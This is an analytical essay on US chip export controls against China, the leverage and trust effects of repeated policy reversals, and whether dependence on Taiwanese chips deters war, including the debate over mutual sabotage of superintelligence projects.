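Broad measures of trade power give mixed results. Using 2022 trade figures, *Economic Power in International Trade* ranks the United States as more powerful than all 79 other economies it covers, including China. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) uses a different measure and, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), finds that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while America has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Both findings can be right, because America could have less power than its size implies and still have more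 than China. But measures of a country's whole trade can miss the importance of a product like magnets, which accounts for little of that trade's value even though a shortage can stop a factory.

By 2026 the exchange had become a tacit bargain. Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). This is the best evidence that chip controls give the United States some leverage, since China apparently supplied the minerals to avoid further controls. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told the newspaper that export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything except perhaps Taiwan. But the bargain also gave China leverage over American chip policy, and it worked poorly. Early in November American officials complained to China's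 vice-premier that magnets were arriving more slowly and in smaller amounts than they had expected.

Washington broke the bargain on 16 November, when BIS announced its rule on remote access. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The timing doesn't look like a planned negotiating move. Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before the announcement, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under criminal investigation. Lutnick was under pressure because his department had been slow to act against Megaspeed. China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures "if the US persists" and asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

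The United States and China each still have something to trade. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* reports that China's suspension of its rare-earth restrictions ends on 10 January 2027. A separate suspension covering gallium, germanium and antimony lasts until November 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to get American licences. BIS could grant more of those licences if China kept exporting rare earths, or China could stop exporting rare earths if BIS refused.

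The United States is responding to Chinese pressure as the investment condition predicts. On 17 November Trump met the leaders of India, Australia and Japan in Manila and promoted deals to reduce their countries' reliance on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals. Liu and Yang find that, more generally, countries that expect disputes adjust their trade to build up their own power.

### Selling chips and renting them

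Just Security compares an AI chip to a generator. A generator's maker cannot control what the owner powers with it, and the owner can later replace it with another maker's, but a utility company keeps control of supply and price. It therefore argues that a government that wants lasting leverage should rent out compute, or export AI models and applications, instead of selling chips.

Ending all chip sales to China in October 2026 would not have reduced its compute that day, but ending its renting of compute abroad would have reduced it by 22%. The Institute for Progress forecast that the share rented abroad would reach 32% by the end of 2027.

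Washington thus restricted renting while its leverage was still growing. Waiting longer would have strengthened the threat, but Chinese models would have become more capable in the meantime. BIS can still offer licences as an incentive, but customers that have switched to Chinese chips by then will have less reason to accept them.

### What the reversals did to trust

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the United States repeatedly tightened and loosened China's access to American chips. Chinese companies judge the risk of a cut-off partly from such changes, and even a loosening shows them that the policy can change within months.

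Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University, told The Straits Times that the most important lesson for China was not to depend on the goodwill of individual American business leaders, however influential. Lenders have also become more cautious, with bankers pausing work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. If political risk makes such loans harder to get, depending on American hardware becomes more expensive even while it is available.

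The day after BIS announced the rule, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu fell by more than 6%, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9%, The Business Times reports. Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt Chinese labs and to bring more customers to SMIC, which could replace the labs' American supply.

The reversals also affect America's partners. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's inconsistency makes planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, which are closely involved in the chip supply chain. It also advises other American allies to be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control, and describes their growing investment in national AI projects as a response. If many of them built alternatives, the United States would lose some of the leverage it has as a hub, including over countries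 it never meant to threaten.

To change China's conduct, Washington has to convince Beijing that it will cut off the supply of chips if China refuses its demands and continue it if China agrees. Congress could make American policy steadier by writing chip controls into law. A law that bars sales would make the cutoff credible, but it would also prevent a president from offering chips in return for a concession.

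### The supplier firm's interest in its customer

A government that threatens to cut off a rival also threatens its own companies' sales. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% to about 17% after the controls began, according to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight* (2024). A company with that much at stake will resist a cut-off. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump to loosen the limits on sales to China. If Beijing expects such lobbying to succeed, it has less reason to take an American threat seriously.

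Chip companies' interest in sales can also mislead their government about how dependent a rival is. McGuire told ChinaTalk that a fixed limit on chip exports was simple, but that a policy of selling chips slightly better than China's best gave American companies a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips were and how many China could make. If the US government relies on those claims, it will underestimate how much China needs American hardware, and so how much the US could ask for in return.

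Nvidia now has much less to lose from export restrictions, because it sells China almost no AI chips and its revenue has grown anyway. Its board has also set up a committee to oversee national security risks and export compliance, according to The Straits Times. Washington can therefore restrict Nvidia's sales to China with little resistance from the company, but there are few direct sales left that Washington could threaten to cut off.

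Chinese factories still need machines from toolmakers such as Besi, which still sell a lot to China, so a threat to withhold those machines could have more effect than a threat to withhold Nvidia's chips. But carrying it out would make some toolmakers lose a large part of their business, and many of them are in countries whose governments would have to agree or give in to American pressure.

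## Whether dependence on Taiwan's chips makes war less likely

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island, as its own territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Most of the world's advanced AI chips are made there, so whether the United States supplies China with them may also affect the risk of war. A war that stopped production would hurt both American companies and any Chinese companies that use those chips. If Washington had already cut the Chinese companies off, they would have less to lose, and Beijing might even see an advantage in stopping America's supply.

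### What each side would lose

CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (about 2023) says TSMC makes around 90% of the world's leading-edge chips. The share is higher for AI chips. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) says Taiwan produces virtually all of the chips that leading models need. Both shares have probably fallen slightly, because TSMC has made some advanced chips in Arizona since 2025. But in August 2025 the Arizona chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade would have cut off their supply too.

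China depends on Taiwan for much more than AI chips. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022), published two months before the first US controls on AI chips, estimated that Chinese companies could make about 6% of the chips their consumer electronics industry needed. TSMC supplied 70% of the rest, or about two-thirds of the total. Asia Times gives a lower figure of about one-third for Taiwan's share of China's semiconductors, probably because it counts all chips and not just those for consumer electronics. The US controls don't restrict most of this trade, so China would still lose access to a great many chips in a war, even if it already had no access to Nvidia's.

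If Taiwan stopped producing chips for a year, the United States would lose far more new AI compute than China would. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, Nvidia makes about 26 times as much compute as Huawei, and nearly all of Nvidia's depends on Taiwan, while Huawei relies on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

A stoppage might still not let China catch up. Its companies would presumably lose the chips they rent abroad, and by the Institute for Progress's figures, a year of Huawei's output would do little more than replace them. American labs would keep the chips they already have. The stoppage would prevent America from extending its lead for a time, but it would do enormous damage to China's economy.

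### Shared dependence as a deterrent

People who think chips protect Taiwan call them its "silicon shield". They argue that China would hesitate to attack because it needs the factories, and that other countries would be more likely to defend the island because they need them too.

In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) accept that trade can deter war but disagree with the usual explanation of how. They think the amount of trade matters less than whether it includes goods that a country can't replace or capture. Russia could withstand losing its European energy customers after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 because it found other buyers for much of its energy. A country that seized TSMC's factories would still need lithography machines from the Netherlands, optics from Germany, design software mostly from the United States and chemicals from Japan. ASML and TSMC have also reportedly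 prepared a way to disable the most advanced machines remotely.

Pham and Scholten argue that TSMC's factories would be a reason to invade Taiwan if they could make chips from Taiwanese inputs alone. They think TSMC's reliance on foreign suppliers helps protect Taiwan, but that American export controls are weakening this protection. China now has to replace its own foreign suppliers in peacetime, so it would have fewer left to lose in a war. Hsu (2022), a former member of Taiwan's parliament, gave the same warning soon after the first controls, writing that a complete cut-off from advanced chips could leave China with "nothing to lose by invading".

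Taiwan's chip industry might deter China from war in two ways. War would end China's own supply of chips, which deters it only if it is a customer. Captured factories would also be useless to China, whether or not it buys from them. American sales of chips to China strengthen only the first deterrent. Sales of chipmaking tools would weaken both, since China would need Taiwan less and might learn to run captured factories.

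Pham and Scholten say their case against broad controls assumes that the danger of war is spread over many years. Someone who expects a crisis by 2028 and calm afterwards could reasonably prefer a technological edge now.

### Trade-expectations theory

The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks present trade is the wrong thing to look at. In Copeland (2022), *When Trade Leads to War*, published that August, he argues that trade makes a country richer but also leaves it exposed to a cut-off. Which effect wins depends on what its leaders expect:

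- If they expect trade to continue, they accept dependence and avoid conflicts that would endanger it.
- If they expect to lose access, they foresee economic decline and then military decline, and force may look better now than later.

Suppose foreign chips are worth 100 a year to China and a war would end the supply. If China expects the supply to last ten years without a war, it would lose chips worth 1,000 by fighting. If it expects Washington to cut the supply off after a year anyway, it would lose only 100, even though it buys the same number of chips today. Under a complete ban, it would have no foreign chip supply to lose.

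On this theory, how Washington supplies chips matters as much as whether it does. Selling China chips in order to threaten it later creates dependence and gives Beijing reason to expect a cutoff. The repeated reversals since April 2025 would have had a similar effect. Copeland advised assuring Beijing that it would keep getting chips from Taiwan, though not the Dutch machines for making them. But he acknowledged that open trade can help a dependent country become a long-term threat.

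Washington did the opposite two months later. Four years after the first controls, China had not attacked Taiwan, which counts against any simple version of the theory that a cut-off soon leads to war. It counts less against Copeland's version, because the controls covered a small part of China's trade, Chinese companies could still rent or smuggle restricted chips, and Beijing could hope to make its own. A country that can end its dependence peacefully has less reason to go to war over it. If so, China's progress towards making its own chips removes one motive for war but also makes war less damaging to China.

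### The comparison with Japan in 1941

Copeland compares a possible cut-off of Taiwanese chips with the American oil embargo on Japan. Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, and the United States responded by freezing Japan's assets, which in practice ended oil sales to Japan. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began to seize the oil-producing colonies of South-East Asia. Commentators have since repeated the comparison. An article in 19FortyFive describes an "eerie echo" of the 1930s in the pressure on China, but grants that conditions are very different.

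The embargo is good evidence that a dependent country may choose war when it loses something vital and can seize a replacement. The evidence that the embargo alone caused the war is weaker. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and Washington imposed the embargo because Japan was already expanding. China has done nothing comparable during the period of export controls.

Oil also differs from AI chips in ways that mostly make war less attractive.

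| | Oil for Japan in 1941 | AI chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| After sales stop | Ships and aircraft use up the stock | Installed chips keep working for years |
| Domestic supply | Very little | Slower chips, in growing numbers |
| What conquest brings | Oil fields that can produce again | Factories that need foreign tools and materials |
| Military need | A fleet can't sail without fuel | Many weapons can use older chips |

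Japan's navy had to act before its fuel ran out. China's armed forces have no such deadline, because a chip shortage slows their modernisation but does not stop their ships. The comparison with Japan would be stronger if Washington also cut China off from the ordinary Taiwanese chips in its phones, cars and factories. Copeland reports that in June 2022 a prominent Chinese economist said China should seize Taiwan's chip factories if America imposed sanctions like those on Russia, which went far beyond anything Washington has done over AI.

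### Politics, captured factories and Arizona

Many Taiwan specialists think both sides of this debate exaggerate the importance of chips. China wanted to rule Taiwan before the island had a chip industry, and CFR thinks China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost. In its view, the chip trade discourages China from using force but does not reduce its desire for unification. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) likewise argues that the factories are a weak deterrent if Beijing believes it is about to lose the island permanently.

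It also describes Taiwan's chip factories as a weak temptation, a "hollow prize" that China could not keep running. CFR points out that the factories need continuing support from American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so their new owners couldn't even maintain the existing equipment. TSMC's engineers might also leave or refuse to work. But these obstacles wouldn't matter to a government that wanted to stop the factories from producing chips.

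Supporters of denial can also argue that a China with weaker AI would be more cautious. The PLA would have less computing power for combining sensor data and advising commanders, so its generals might be less sure of winning. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry instead that leaders who think they are falling permanently behind will feel pressure to act. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how Beijing expects the gap to change. Waiting makes sense if it expects Huawei to narrow the gap, but less so if it expects the gap to widen every year, as Epoch AI's comparison with Nvidia suggests it may for some time.

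The move of chip production to the United States complicates this. TSMC has committed more than $100 billion to new American factories, packaging plants and a research centre, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not expect meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030. The Stimson Center also thinks American factories will add to Taiwanese production without replacing it in the foreseeable future. Once America has its own supply, an attack on Taiwan would slow American AI much less, so a Chinese leader who wanted to slow it would have a reason to attack before then. Pham and Scholten worry that America would be less willing to fight for Taiwan's factories if it had its own. They favour building some plants in Arizona but leaving the rest of the supply chain spread among allies.

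### Striking first because a rival is ahead

The fear that a country losing the AI race might attack goes beyond Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would sit still while a rival built superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument:

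1. A country that alone had superintelligence could quickly develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. Its rivals couldn't rely on promises that it wouldn't use them, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could sabotage it. Large data centres are hard to hide or bury, AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years.
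4. Knowing this, each country would avoid the most threatening steps, above all handing AI research over entirely to AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states will be deterred from seeking AI dominance because their rivals would sabotage the attempt, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Taiwan is the obvious place to block the chip supply chain, so if the argument is right, America's dependence on the island gives China a means of sabotage as well as a motive for war.

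Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a country that stops its programme loses as much as one whose programme a rival destroys (quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja). They also warn of attacks based on poor intelligence about how far a rival has got. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that countries can't observe one another's progress reliably enough for deterrence to work. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart.

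Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that the race itself creates the danger of a mistaken attack, with or without their proposals. They want governments to agree on warning steps and ways to check each other's projects, so that sabotage is less likely to come as a surprise. They defend MAIM but concede that a country falling behind may have reason to strike.

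Even so, an attack on Taiwan would be a poor way to stop superintelligence. If America were a few months from building it, it would use chips it already had, and cutting off new deliveries would come too late. If America were ten years away, it could rebuild production elsewhere. A blockade would be most effective against a project a few years from completion, but that is when Beijing would be least certain that the threat was real.

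In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a country safely destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons. The rival could use decoys, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead, and the attacker could never fully test its plan. China has nuclear weapons, so on this view it could fall far behind in AI without facing conquest. Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that peace depends on what leaders believe, and that a mistaken fear of losing the deterrent could still lead to an attack.

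Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, looked at three ways such fears could lead to war over AI that matches human performance across most tasks, and judged each unlikely. They also found that a country would be more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on such AI than to prevent one, which would make the leading country the more likely attacker. A longer American lead could therefore tempt Washington to attack, as well as frighten Beijing.

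Other critics of MAIM want to make first strikes less attractive to everyone. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever wins the race. A second source of advanced chips outside Taiwan would fit that advice.

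### How little outsiders know about Beijing's calculations

Almost all of these arguments rest on assumptions about what China's leaders ought to want. There is very little direct evidence that those leaders have considered chips in deciding whether to attack Taiwan, or that chips made them more or less willing to do so. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call China's political system opaque and say it is debatable whether Xi Jinping thinks human-level AI is close. Xi has ordered the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, but that order doesn't show whether he has decided to invade or how chips affect his decision.

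In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China fired missiles and restricted imports of Taiwanese farm products but left the chip trade alone. Copeland takes this as a sign that dependence on the chips restrained China. That is plausible for a trade dispute, where Beijing could choose which goods to restrict. A war would cut off the chips whatever Beijing chose, so the episode is weaker evidence of whether China would accept losing them to gain Taiwan.

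China's refusal of most H200s is also hard to interpret. Beijing may be preparing for a conflict in which foreign supply would stop, or it may only be protecting Huawei's sales. Either way, the refusal limits how far Washington can strengthen the silicon shield by offering more AI chips, because dependence can deter China only if China accepts it.
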